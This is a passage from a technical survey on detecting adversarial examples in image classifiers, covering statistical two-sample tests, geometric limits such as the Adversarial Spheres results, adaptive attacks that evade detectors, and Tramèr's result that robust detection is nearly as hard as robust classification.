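The result is zero if inputs are as similar across the two sets as they are within them. To judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, the tester pools the two sets, splits the pool at random into two new sets and measures the gap again, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a gap as large as the original, the tester concludes that the distributions differ.

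On MNIST, the test needed sets of 50 images to detect the fast gradient sign method in all 200 trials. It needed 100 for an attack that altered about 16 pixels per image, and 10 for an attack on a linear classifier. It never reliably detected an attack on decision trees that changed one pixel on average. The results on Android apps and medical data were similar, except that the test also detected the decision-tree attack there.

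The fast gradient test used large perturbations that changed pixels by up to 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1, which allows an L2 norm of up to 7.7. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled an MNIST classifier with an average L2 norm of only 2.05.

Carlini and Wagner reran the two-sample test with that attack. With sets of 100 images, the test could not distinguish adversarial images from normal ones. On CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 images, the entire test set. They concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial inputs without significant changes.

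The CIFAR-10 result is less surprising given that the Gaussian kernel depends only on the distances between images. Two images that differ by 0.2 at every pixel are 11 units apart. In the same paper, perturbations that fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network had an average L2 norm of 0.17, and altering two images by that much changes the distance between them by at most 0.34.

### Better tests

A test that fails to detect a difference between two distributions doesn't prove that they are the same. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, and the Gaussian-kernel test again failed to detect a difference. They attributed this to the test, because a Gaussian kernel on pixels weights every part of the image equally and earlier researchers had not tuned its bandwidth to the task.

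They also found a fault that produces false alarms. Shuffling assumes that the inputs are independent, but an attacker may make many adversarial images from one photograph. A test that counts four altered copies of a photograph as four separate pieces of evidence can find a difference where none exists.

Their replacement compares images mainly by their features in the classifier's next-to-last layer. It tunes the kernel on part of the suspect set, then tests the rest with a resampling method that allows for dependence. With sets of 500 images and perturbations of at most 8 of the 256 brightness levels, it had the highest detection rate against all six attacks among the tests they compared. They also tried MMD on scores based on the Mahalanobis distance, but dropped that version because it flagged normal sets far more often than the intended 5%.

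Gao and colleagues then designed an attack to fool the classifier while keeping the images close to normal data. Only 61% of these images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack, and the test still detected them as a set. However, the attack had to target a version of the test with fixed settings, because the real test is retuned for each suspect set.

Later work has reduced the number of inputs needed. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured two other properties of the features, their spread and how they vary when random noise is added to the image. The table gives detection rates (%) for PGD attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, with perturbations of at most 4 brightness levels and a 5% false alarm rate. The adaptive attack is also designed to evade the particular test.

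| Test | 10 inputs | 50 inputs | 10 inputs, adaptive | 50 inputs, adaptive | 50 inputs, 10 of them adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 29.2 | 83.2 | – | – | 5.2 |
| Spread | 100 | 100 | 18.6 | 61.4 | 77.8 |
| Response to noise | 48.6 | 100 | 38.8 | 91.4 | 6.6 |
| Both combined | 100 | 100 | 81.8 | 100 | 35.0 |

These results are strong evidence that the attacks change the distribution of features. An attacker who knew about the spread test could hide much of that change, but the combined test still caught every adaptive set of 50. In the last column, where four fifths of the inputs were normal, the combined test missed most sets, and Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance.

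### From sets to single inputs

An attack can be easy to detect in a large set of inputs but hard to detect in any single one. Suppose the scores of normal inputs follow a standard Gaussian and an attack raises each score by 0.3. For single inputs, the AUROC is 58%, and a threshold that rejects 1% of normal inputs detects about 2% of adversarial ones. But the average score of 100 inputs has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the attack shifts it by three standard deviations. A test on the average detects 91% of adversarial sets at a false alarm rate of 5%.

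Some of the new tests can't be used on a single input, even in principle. Zhou and colleagues estimate the spread by comparing pairs of inputs within the suspect set, so their method needs at least two inputs. It suits an operator who can collect recent queries and check them together. Gao and colleagues suggest a similar use, in which a company checks a dataset for adversarial images before training on it.

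The tests also respond to harmless changes. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, the energy distance, a measure related to MMD, was 0.1 between normal training and test digits and 0.6 for the strongest fast gradient attack. Blurring the digits raised it to 1.0. Zhou and colleagues warn that their test may detect any shift in the properties it measures, whether or not an attacker caused it.

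### Errors on the surface of the data

To test whether errors can lie exactly where normal data lie, researchers need a dataset whose true distribution they know. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built one in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as "Adversarial Spheres". It consists of random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. The classifier has to predict which sphere each point is on.

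They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it then made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They attacked it with a version of PGD that pulls the point back onto its own sphere after every step, so the altered point always keeps its true label and remains a possible input. The attack still found errors, and the nearest one it found was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

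The density is the same everywhere on a given sphere, so a detector that used the true density would give an altered point on that sphere exactly the same score as the original, and its AUROC would be 50%. The errors are pockets in the sense of Szegedy and colleagues, since random sampling almost never finds them, but they are rare only because they are small. In principle, a detector could reject the whole error region and still accept nearly all normal inputs. It would need information about where the classifier goes wrong, and the density of normal data doesn't contain that information.

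Even comparing whole sets of inputs can fail on these spheres. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) describes a mapping that takes every data point to an "adversarial" counterpart and leaves the data distribution unchanged, so no two-sample test could tell the originals from the counterparts at any sample size.

### Why the errors are so close

Gilmer and colleagues prove that errors on the inner sphere must be close to most points if the classifier makes any appreciable number of them. Let $\mu(E)$ be the share of the sphere that the classifier mislabels, and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. In $n$ dimensions, $d(E)$ can be at most about

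$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability $p$. The proof has three steps.

1. Of all regions that cover a given share of a sphere, the one farthest from the other points on average is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off. This is a known theorem of geometry, and it means that no other arrangement of the errors can keep them farther away.
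2. In high dimensions, nearly all points lie close to the equator, whichever direction we call north. The height of a random point above the equator is roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions.
3. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere therefore has its edge 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.104. A typical point sits near height zero, so it is about 0.104 from the cap.

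To double that distance, the classifier would have to cut its error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distances were close to the limit.

The theorem assumes that the data cover the sphere evenly and that the classifier makes some errors. It doesn't imply that every classifier must make errors. A classifier that measures distance from the centre separates the two spheres perfectly, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that should learn a nearly perfect, robust classifier from a modest number of points.

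A simpler network in the experiment shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. After a rotation of the axes, it computes the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$ from a point's 500 coordinates and classifies the point as inner if the result is below 1. For a random point on the inner sphere, the squares add up to 1 and are spread over all the coordinates, so the weighted sum is close to the average of the $\alpha_i$. If that average is 0.8, the classification is almost always right. But if a single $\alpha_i$ is 1.2, an inner-sphere point on that axis has a weighted sum of 1.2 and is misclassified as outer. When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points, most of its coefficients were outside the range that guarantees perfect accuracy, yet it made no errors on 20 million test points. After training on 50 million points, every coefficient was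 within the range and no adversarial inputs remained.

### Adding a detector

The tendency of high-dimensional data to crowd together like this is called concentration of measure, and it applies to Gaussian data too. If a region has probability $\mu$ under a standard Gaussian, the share of points that lie within a distance $t$ of it is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + t\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. The number of dimensions does not appear.

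Suppose that the images of one class follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, that the classifier mislabels 2% of them, and that the detector rejects 1%. Then at least 1% of the images are both mislabelled and accepted. By the formula, at least half of all images in the class lie within 2.33 of such an image, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. These distances are small compared with the typical distance of an image from the centre, which is 55.4. The result holds for any detector with a 1% false positive rate.

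The formula assumes that the data vary equally in all directions. If they don't, it measures distance in standard deviations, and 2.33 standard deviations along a high-variance direction may be a large change to an image.

Gilmer and colleagues found this on MNIST. They cut off a region at the far end of the first principal component that held 1% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to that region was 6.59. An ordinary network mislabelled 0.7% of the digits, but the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would allow a similar error rate with errors about five times as far away, so the theorem can't explain why real networks' errors are so close.

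They also cut off a region along a direction in which the digits barely vary. The region held only about 0.01% of the digits, yet its average distance from them was 0.084. An image moved into such a region leaves the normal data almost immediately, and a detector that weights this direction heavily could catch it. On MNIST, a classifier's nearest errors may well lie off the data, as Premise 2 requires.

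### Patterns that people do not notice

A perturbation can also change an image's label by moving the image into the normal data of another class. Zhou and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that attacks often exploit "non-robust features", which are patterns that help predict the label in normal data but that a small change can reverse. People may not notice these patterns.

Suppose that cats and dogs differ in shape and also differ slightly in 1,000 measurements. Each measurement averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A single measurement is almost useless for predicting the label, but a classifier that adds up all 1,000 is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker subtracts 0.2 from each measurement of a cat, the measurements follow exactly the distribution for dogs, so the classifier labels the cat a dog.

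No detector that uses only these measurements can tell the altered cats from real dogs, even if it models each class's density perfectly. A detector that also models the shape could flag the altered cats, because a cat's shape never normally comes with a dog's measurements. Whether the attack lands outside the normal data therefore depends on what the detector measures. A classifier may discard the shape in its later layers if it can predict the label without it, and a detector fitted to those layers could not detect the mismatch.

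Something like this may have happened in a CIFAR-10 test by Carlini and Wagner. They took features from the last hidden layer and estimated their density under the class the network predicted. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image had a higher density than the original.

### Conditions under which there are none

*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) proves a result that seems to contradict the spheres experiment. The model is a Bayesian neural network, which averages the predictions of many networks that have different weights but all fit the training data. Where there are no data, the networks' predictions can differ, so the average becomes uncertain.

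They measure the disagreement by the mutual information between the weights and the label,

$$I = H\big(\text{average prediction}\big) - \text{average of } H\big(\text{each network's prediction}\big),$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how uncertain a prediction is. If every network gives an image a 50% chance of being a cat, the two terms are equal and $I$ is zero. The image is ambiguous, but the networks agree about it. If half the networks are certain that it is a cat and half that it is a dog, $I$ is 1 bit.

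The proof requires two conditions.

- The network gives the same answer for every version of an input that has the same true label. A network that separates the spheres would have to ignore rotation, for example.
- Disagreement rises fast enough away from the training data and all their equivalent versions.

Gal and Smith count an input as adversarial only if the model is confident about the wrong label, for instance with a probability above 90%. The model assigns each training point its correct label with certainty and, because its output is continuous, stays confident of that label within a small ball around the point. Outside these balls, the second condition keeps the disagreement above 0.47 bits, so the average prediction must lie between 10% and 90%. Every input therefore gets either a confident correct label or no confident label, which means the network in effect needs no separate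 detector.

Without the first condition, the model could achieve this by being unsure about everything except the training images. On the spheres, a network that ignores rotation needs only one training point from each sphere, because the rotations of that point cover the whole surface. Gal and Smith conclude that if a model captures such regularities, any adversarial inputs must lie in regions of low density. This is compatible with the experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, whose networks had to learn from examples that rotation doesn't matter. The networks in which the attack found errors had not learned this completely.

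Gal and Smith say they have not proved that such a network exists. To see how close a real one could come, they made an artificial version of MNIST with a known density, using a trained generator to turn pairs of numbers into images of 0s, 1s and 4s. When they attacked an ordinary network, the density fell on average as the images became adversarial, which supports Premise 2. But these images vary in only two ways, far fewer than photographs do, so they form a two-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. On average, only about 0.3% of the squared length of a random perturbation lies along such a surface, so almost any perturbation leaves it.

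They then approximated the Bayesian average with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method of sampling weights. An attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.1 changed the Bayesian network's label for 14% of the images, while random noise of the same size changed it for 10%. For the ordinary network, the figures were 52% and 3%. With a limit of 0.2 per pixel, the attack succeeded on 32% of images against the Bayesian network and 97% against the ordinary one.

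Hamiltonian Monte Carlo doesn't scale well to large datasets. Dropout, an approximation that needs less compute, runs the same network many times with random units switched off. Gal and Smith found "holes" in its uncertainty, regions far from the training data where the network was still confident. They used these holes to make meaningless images that the network labelled with high confidence. Combining several dropout networks closed some of the holes, but not all.

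The first condition is even harder to meet. Nobody can list all the changes that leave a photograph's true label the same, and Gal and Smith acknowledge the difficulty. They point out that convolutional networks have low uncertainty on new images from the same source as the training images, and take this as a sign that these networks capture many of the changes. But low uncertainty on normal images is weak evidence that the networks capture the changes an attacker would choose. Taken literally, the condition also covers small adversarial perturbations, since they leave the true label unchanged. A classifier that met it would label the altered images correctly and have little need for a detector.

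## Can an attacker make the score look normal?

An oblivious attack searches for any misclassified input, so whether the detector accepts the result is largely luck. An attacker who knows about the detector can restrict the search to misclassified inputs that it accepts. Under Premise 3, almost none of these exist within the attacker's budget.

### Where three sets overlap

Suppose the attacker starts from an input $x$ with label $y$. An adaptive attack needs an altered input $x'$ that belongs to all of these sets:

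- $B$, the inputs within the budget, where $\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon$.
- $M$, the inputs that get a label other than $y$, where $f(x') \ne y$.
- $A$, the acceptance region, where $s(x') \le \tau$.

Any two of $B$, $M$ and $A$ can overlap even when no input lies in all three. $B$ and $A$ overlap whenever the detector accepts the original input. $M$ and $A$ overlap because the detector accepts normal inputs of other classes. For example, if the original shows a cat, any ordinary photograph of a dog lies in both. Premise 3 is therefore the claim that the overlap of $M$ and $A$ is more than $\epsilon$ away from nearly every normal input.

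We can measure that distance in the earlier example with two classes centred at (0,0) and (6,0). The classifier changes its label where the horizontal coordinate is 3, and the detector accepts a point if it lies within 3.03 of the predicted class's centre. Suppose the attacker starts at (0,2.5).

To change the label, the attacker only has to move the input 3.0 to the right, to (3, 2.5). But that point is 3.91 from the second centre, (6, 0), so the detector rejects it. To also pass the detector, the attacker has to reach the circle of radius 3.03 around that centre. The starting point is 6.5 from the centre, so the nearest point of the circle is $6.5 - 3.03 = 3.47$ away, at about (3.20, 1.17). This point is past the boundary, so it gets the wrong label, and the detector accepts it because it is on the circle.

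The detector raises the minimum perturbation budget for a successful attack from 3.0 to 3.47, or by about 16%. The attack is impossible with a budget of 3.2, because each pair of sets overlaps but no point lies in all three, and it succeeds with a budget of 3.5.

The increase depends on the starting point. From (0,1), the perturbation an attacker needs grows from 3.0 to 3.05, but from (0,0) it does not grow. The defender can force a larger perturbation by rejecting a larger share of normal inputs. From (0,2), the attacker needs 3.29 at a false positive rate of 1% and 4.18 at a rate of 10%. The required perturbation also grows when the classes are farther apart.

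The detector can add less protection in higher dimensions. Suppose the two classes are standard Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions, with centres still 6 apart. A typical point of the first class has a squared distance of about 3,072 from its own centre. If it starts level with that centre along the line joining the two centres, and moves 3 units along that line to the boundary, its squared distance from the second centre is about 3,081. The detector accepts squared distances up to about 3,260, so the smallest change that flips the label already passes. The detector forces a larger change only for the few points that start very close to the threshold.

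Real data hardly vary in some directions, and a detector can assign a high anomaly score to inputs that move far along them. To keep the score normal, the attacker then has to find a different change to the input that still produces the wrong label. How much larger that change must be depends on the classifier and the data, so researchers have to measure it.

### Searching with the gradient

In the plane, we can find the cheapest attack with a ruler. For an image, the attacker can turn the three conditions into a single quantity and minimise it:

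$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 \;+\; c\,\ell(x+\delta) \;+\; \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; s(x+\delta)-\tau\big).$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is the misclassification term from the C&W attack, which falls as the classifier's output moves towards the wrong label. The third penalizes detection and is zero once the detector accepts the input, so the attack doesn't make the input look more normal than necessary. The constants $c$ and $\lambda$ balance the terms.

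Gradient descent minimises the total by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that lowers it fastest. This works well when the score is smooth, meaning that it changes gradually and has a slope at every point. Log-likelihoods and residuals are smooth, and their gradients have simple formulas:

$$\nabla D(x)^2 = 2\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

$$\nabla\big(-\log p(x)\big) = \sum_k r_k(x)\,\Sigma_k^{-1}(x-\mu_k),$$

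$$\nabla Q(x) = 2\,(I-P)(x-\mu).$$

For a mixture, $r_k(x)$ is the responsibility of component $k$ for the input, which EM computes in its E-step. A step against the gradient therefore moves the input towards the centres of the components most likely to have produced it. For a PCA residual, such a step moves the input straight towards the retained subspace.

If the defender fits the model to features, the attacker needs the gradient with respect to the pixels. He gets it by passing the results of the formulas above back through the network's layers, the same calculation he already uses to attack the classifier.

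If a detector has a separate density for each class, its score is smooth except for a jump where the predicted label changes and the detector switches densities. The attacker can avoid the jump by choosing a target label in advance and using only that class's density. In the example, the attacker measures the distance from (6,0) throughout, even while the classifier assigns the point to the first class.

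An attacker can change the input less by minimising all the terms together than by handling them one at a time. If he starts at (0,2.5), moves to (3,2.5) to change the label, and then takes the shortest path into the circle, he ends up 3.71 from his starting point. The joint search finds the point 3.47 away.

### When the search fails

Gradient descent can stop at a point that is better than its neighbours but not good enough, and it works badly if the terms of the loss differ greatly in scale. Carlini and Wagner found that an obvious choice of loss function often makes a defence look much more robust than it is. They compute $\ell$ from the logits because the probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude during an attack, so no single value of $c$ suits the whole search.

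A density has the same problem. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, it varies by hundreds of orders of magnitude, so an attacker who tried to raise it directly would get almost no signal from the gradient. Raising its logarithm instead gives a usable gradient.

Carlini and Wagner had to solve a similar problem for a detector that was itself a neural network. They merged it with the classifier into one function with an extra label for "adversarial". If $Z_F(x)_j$ are the classifier's logits and $Z_D(x)$ is the detector's output, positive when it rejects the input, the extra label gets the value

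$$\big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j.$$

As long as the largest logit is positive, this value exceeds all the others exactly when the detector rejects the input. An ordinary attack on the merged function therefore fools both networks at once. The attack succeeded on every MNIST digit they tried, with perturbations averaging 2.31 in L2 norm instead of 2.05. They chose this form because it is mostly linear, so its values stay on a similar scale.

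Poor scaling can also come from the detector's covariance matrix. In the three-axis example, the variances are 9, 4 and 0.01. If an attack lowers the squared Mahalanobis distance with a step size above 0.01, it overshoots along the third axis by more at every step. With a step size of 0.01 and a misclassification gradient of length 1, it needs at least 500 steps to move the input five units along the first axis. An attack that stops after 100 steps will fail, and the person running it may conclude that the detector is robust. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before the search solves this scaling problem.

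### Imitating a whole set of normal inputs

Tests that compare whole sets of inputs can also supply a penalty for gradient descent. Gao and colleagues' two-sample test had withstood the adaptive attack that they designed for it. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, attacked it again by altering many images together. They minimised

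$$\gamma\,\mathrm{MMD}(X_g,\, X_0+\Delta) + \sum_j L(x_j+\delta_j,\, t_j),$$

where $X_0$ is the set of original images $x_j$, $\Delta$ is the set of their perturbations $\delta_j$, and $X_g$ is a sample of normal images. The first term is the discrepancy between the features of the altered images and those of the normal ones. The second adds up the classifier's errors relative to the target labels $t_j$, so it falls as the images get the labels that the attacker wants. They limited the change to each pixel to 0.03.

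The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues' test caught every set of 50 images from each of three standard attacks. When Kaya and colleagues optimised the features of the next-to-last layer, which the test uses, the test caught only 1% of sets of 100 images, below the 5% of normal sets it would flag by design.

Two-sample tests on most earlier layers still detected 80% to 100% of the same sets. In another trial, an attack on the fifth layer reduced detection there to 3%, but a test on the fourteenth layer detected every set. Kaya and colleagues then penalised the discrepancy at all layers at once. Detection fell to between 0% and 3% at every layer, and 97% of the images still fooled the classifier.

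The weight $\gamma$ controls a trade-off between fooling the classifier and avoiding detection. With $\gamma = 1$, every image fooled the classifier, but Gao and colleagues' test caught 20% of sets of 300. With $\gamma = 32$, 97% of the images fooled the classifier and the test caught 6% of the sets. With $\gamma = 128$, the test caught only 0.3% of the sets, but 58% of the images got the target label. Larger sets give the defender more evidence, and Kaya and colleagues report that detectors needed more than 1,000 adversarial images to perform acceptably against the attack.

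A detector that combines several layers thus gives the attacker more conditions to meet, but the attacker can meet them all at once. Kaya and colleagues also ran the attack against published detectors that judge one input at a time. Without being tailored to each detector, it brought their performance close to chance. The designers of some of these detectors had tested them against adaptive attacks and considered them secure.

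### Earlier evasions of anomaly detectors

Security researchers encountered this problem before research on adversarial images began. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, introduced the idea of a mimicry attack, in which an intruder gets past an anomaly detector by disguising an attack as normal behaviour. They proposed a framework for judging how well a detector resists such attacks and used it to break a published detector.

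Fogla and colleagues (2006) studied blending attacks, which apply the same idea to network traffic. Automated methods altered an attack until its statistics matched the system's normal profile. Kaya and colleagues see their own attack as a counterpart to this older work.

An intruder's disguised attack must still do what he wants, but it does not have to stay close to some original input. This changes the meaning of the set $B$. The defender still has the same problem, which is that harmful behaviour can look normal.

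In 2009, Liu, Ning and Reiter described measurement errors that a residual test can't detect. Power grid operators estimate the state of the grid by fitting a linear model to many measurements, then check the residual, the part of the measurements that doesn't fit the model. A faulty meter usually produces a large residual because its reading disagrees with the rest. But if a set of errors is itself consistent with the linear model, it changes the estimated state and leaves the residual unchanged. For the same reason, a perturbation inside a PCA model's retained subspace doesn't change the PCA residual.

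### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt that a better detector would succeed. He proved that anyone with a detector robust to perturbations of size $\epsilon$ can use it to build a classifier robust to perturbations of size $\epsilon/2$. The classifier would be far too slow to use, but it would need no additional training data.

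Let $g$ be the classifier and detector combined, so that $g$ returns either a label or "reject". We call $g$ robust at a normal input $x$ with label $y$ if it meets two conditions:

- $g$ gives $x$ itself the label $y$.
- For every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$, $g$ returns either $y$ or "reject".

The first condition rules out a detector that is safe only because it rejects everything.

Tramèr builds a new classifier $h$ that always returns a label. Given an input $z$ that an attacker may have altered, $h$ works as follows.

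1. Run $g$ on $z$. If $g$ returns a label, return that label.
2. If $g$ rejects $z$, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that $g$ accepts, and return the label that $g$ gives it.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Now suppose that $g$ is robust at $x$ and that an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $z$. We need to show that $h$ returns $y$.

If $g$ accepts $z$, it must give the label $y$, because $z$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

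If $g$ rejects $z$, the search in step 2 must find something, because $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ and $g$ accepts $x$. The search may find a different input $x'$ instead. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|x'-x\| \le \|x'-z\| + \|z-x\| \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

So $x'$ is also within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Since $g$ accepts $x'$ and is robust at $x$, it labels $x'$ as $y$, and $h$ returns $y$. Step 3 never applies. Therefore $h$ is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ at every input where $g$ is robust at distance $\epsilon$.

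The two-component example illustrates the construction if we put the centres 20 apart. The two acceptance circles are then 13.94 apart, so the detector is robust with $\epsilon = 13.9$ for every point that it accepts and labels correctly. Suppose an attacker moves the point (3,0) by 6.9, to (9.9,0), which the detector rejects. A search within 6.95 of (9.9,0) reaches the first circle but not the second, so every accepted point it finds has the right label.

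Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two errors, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. If only one error occurred, the receiver can also correct it by choosing the nearer valid message, which turns 001 into 000. In general, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

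The search in step 2 makes $h$ impractical. Even if each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image could take only two values, there would be more than $10^{924}$ images to check. Gradient descent could search faster, but it might miss the accepted input that the proof relies on.

The reduction also works in the other direction. Given a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$, a defender can build a detector that rejects an input whenever the classifier gives a different label to some point within $\epsilon/2$ of it. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ and the detector accepts the result. The midpoint of the move is within $\epsilon/2$ of both ends. The midpoint gets the right label because the classifier is robust around $x$, and the altered input gets the same label as the midpoint because the detector accepted it. The altered input therefore gets the right label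 too. The drawback is that the detector also rejects every normal input within $\epsilon/2$ of a decision boundary.

Some known limits on classifiers therefore also apply to detectors. If no classifier, however slow, can exceed a certain robust accuracy at distance $\epsilon$, then no detector can exceed that accuracy at distance $2\epsilon$. Results showing only that a robust classifier would take too long to compute don't apply to detectors, because $h$ itself takes too long to compute.

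### What published detection results would imply

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each one, he calculated the robust accuracy its results would imply for a classifier at half the perturbation size, then compared it with that of the best classifier known at the time. In 12 cases, the implied accuracy was higher, often by a wide margin.

Most detection papers don't report the quantity that the theorem needs, so he computed a lower bound:

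$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \;\ge\; 1 - (\text{false positive rate} + \text{share of attacks missed} + \text{error on normal inputs}).$$

For example, a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021) had a false positive rate of 20% and missed at most 19% of attacks, and its classifier mislabelled 5% of normal images. Subtracting these three rates from 100% gives a bound of 56% for perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 4, which implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a norm of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%. The bound is conservative because it counts an image twice if it causes two kinds of error. Tramèr couldn't compute a bound for papers that reported only an AUROC.

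Several of the 14 closely resemble the detectors described earlier. They include the feature mixtures of Miller and colleagues, the tied-covariance detector of Kimin Lee and colleagues, and a kernel density detector by Reuben Feinman and colleagues. The list also includes Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper, which introduced the variance of whitened coefficients as a score.

| Detector | Dataset | Perturbation size for the detector | Implied robust accuracy at half that size | Best classifier at half that size |
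|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

Tramèr thinks such a gap is more likely to mean that a fairly simple statistical test isn't robust than that its designers unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification. Other researchers had already broken several of the 14 detectors with stronger attacks.

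Most of the results came from fixed attacks designed without regard to the detector. Tramèr treated these results as estimates of what the best possible attack could do. They may be accurate as reports about those particular attacks, but the check shows that we can't also treat them as evidence for Premise 3.

Even results from adaptive attacks can fail the check. Raghuram and colleagues tested their detector on MNIST with adaptive perturbations of up to 8.9 in L2 norm, and their figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 74% at half that size. But 8.9 is much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed that much change can usually replace the image with a genuine picture of another digit, which a working detector must accept. The adaptive attack in their test evidently did not find these replacements.

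### Comparison with current records

Tramèr's comparison used the best classifiers of 2022, and later ones are more robust. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, measures accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the record on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%, where the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255, and on ImageNet from 59.56% to 62.12%, where the limit is 4/255. The method takes a classifier already trained on attacked images and replaces feature values close to their average with the average, which removes small variations that an attacker could use. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists these figures as the highest, and the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024.

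Some of the old detection results would still beat these records. Lee and colleagues' results imply at least 81% on CIFAR-10 at 10/255, above the current record at the easier limit of 8/255. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results imply at least 76% on ImageNet at 5/255, while the record at 4/255 is 62.12%. Miller and colleagues' results are harder to compare directly. The record for L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10 is 87.28% at a norm of 0.5, and their results imply 75% at nearly three times that norm.

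The comparison favors the detectors, because some of the later classifiers used much more training data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained their best classifier on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% on CIFAR-10. The classifier in Tramèr's construction needs only the data used to build the detector.

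Robust classifiers also lose accuracy on normal images. According to Bunzel, the record-holding robust classifier on CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of normal images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Tramèr's construction avoids this loss, since $h$ is at least as accurate on normal images as the detector it comes from. A detector that made an ordinary classifier robust without rejecting many normal images would therefore imply that a classifier exists that is both more robust and more accurate than today's robust ones.

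These records give a simple test for new results. A detector that keeps more than 75.28% of CIFAR-10 images safe from every perturbation of up to 16/255 implies a classifier that would lead the ranking at 8/255. A figure above 90% would be even more surprising. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas to many training runs to predict how accurate larger ones would be under attack, and the predictions level off near 90% at 8/255, even with unlimited computation and data. In a small study, they estimated that people also classify only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because about a tenth no longer fit their original labels. A detector above that level would imply a way to recover the original label from images in which people can't see it.

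### What the reduction leaves open

By Tramèr's theorem, a robust detector would imply a robust but slow classifier. Such a detector is still possible, since a slow robust classifier might be easier to find than a fast one. Tramèr doubts that it would be, because the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of data. For a problem with two Gaussian classes, earlier researchers proved that a robust classifier needs more data however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on attacked images can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images and still do badly on new ones, which also suggests that they need more data.

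This evidence is indirect. Bartoldson and colleagues improved robustness by increasing computation and data together, but they estimate that reaching human performance this way would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors then in use. They used most of the extra computation for training, whereas Tramèr's classifier uses it to label each input. Nobody has shown how much extra computation at that stage could help.

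The factor of two also allows detectors to be useful, since a detector may withstand perturbations twice as large as a classifier can. Results with mathematical guarantees suggest that this ratio is about right. Tramèr cites a classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255, and a detector with 37% for changes of up to 8/255. When both limits are doubled, the classifier has 33% at 8/255 and the detector has 32% at 16/255. He warns that guaranteed results are weaker evidence for his argument, because unlimited computation clearly helps in proving robustness. A very slow program could check every possible perturbation and prove robustness that faster methods fail to prove.

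The theorem covers detectors that test one input at a time, so it does not apply directly to an operator who collects hundreds of queries and tests them together. It also does not limit how well a detector can do against attackers who don't know about the detector, because robustness at $x$ means that every perturbation within the budget fails, including ones a particular attacker would never think of.

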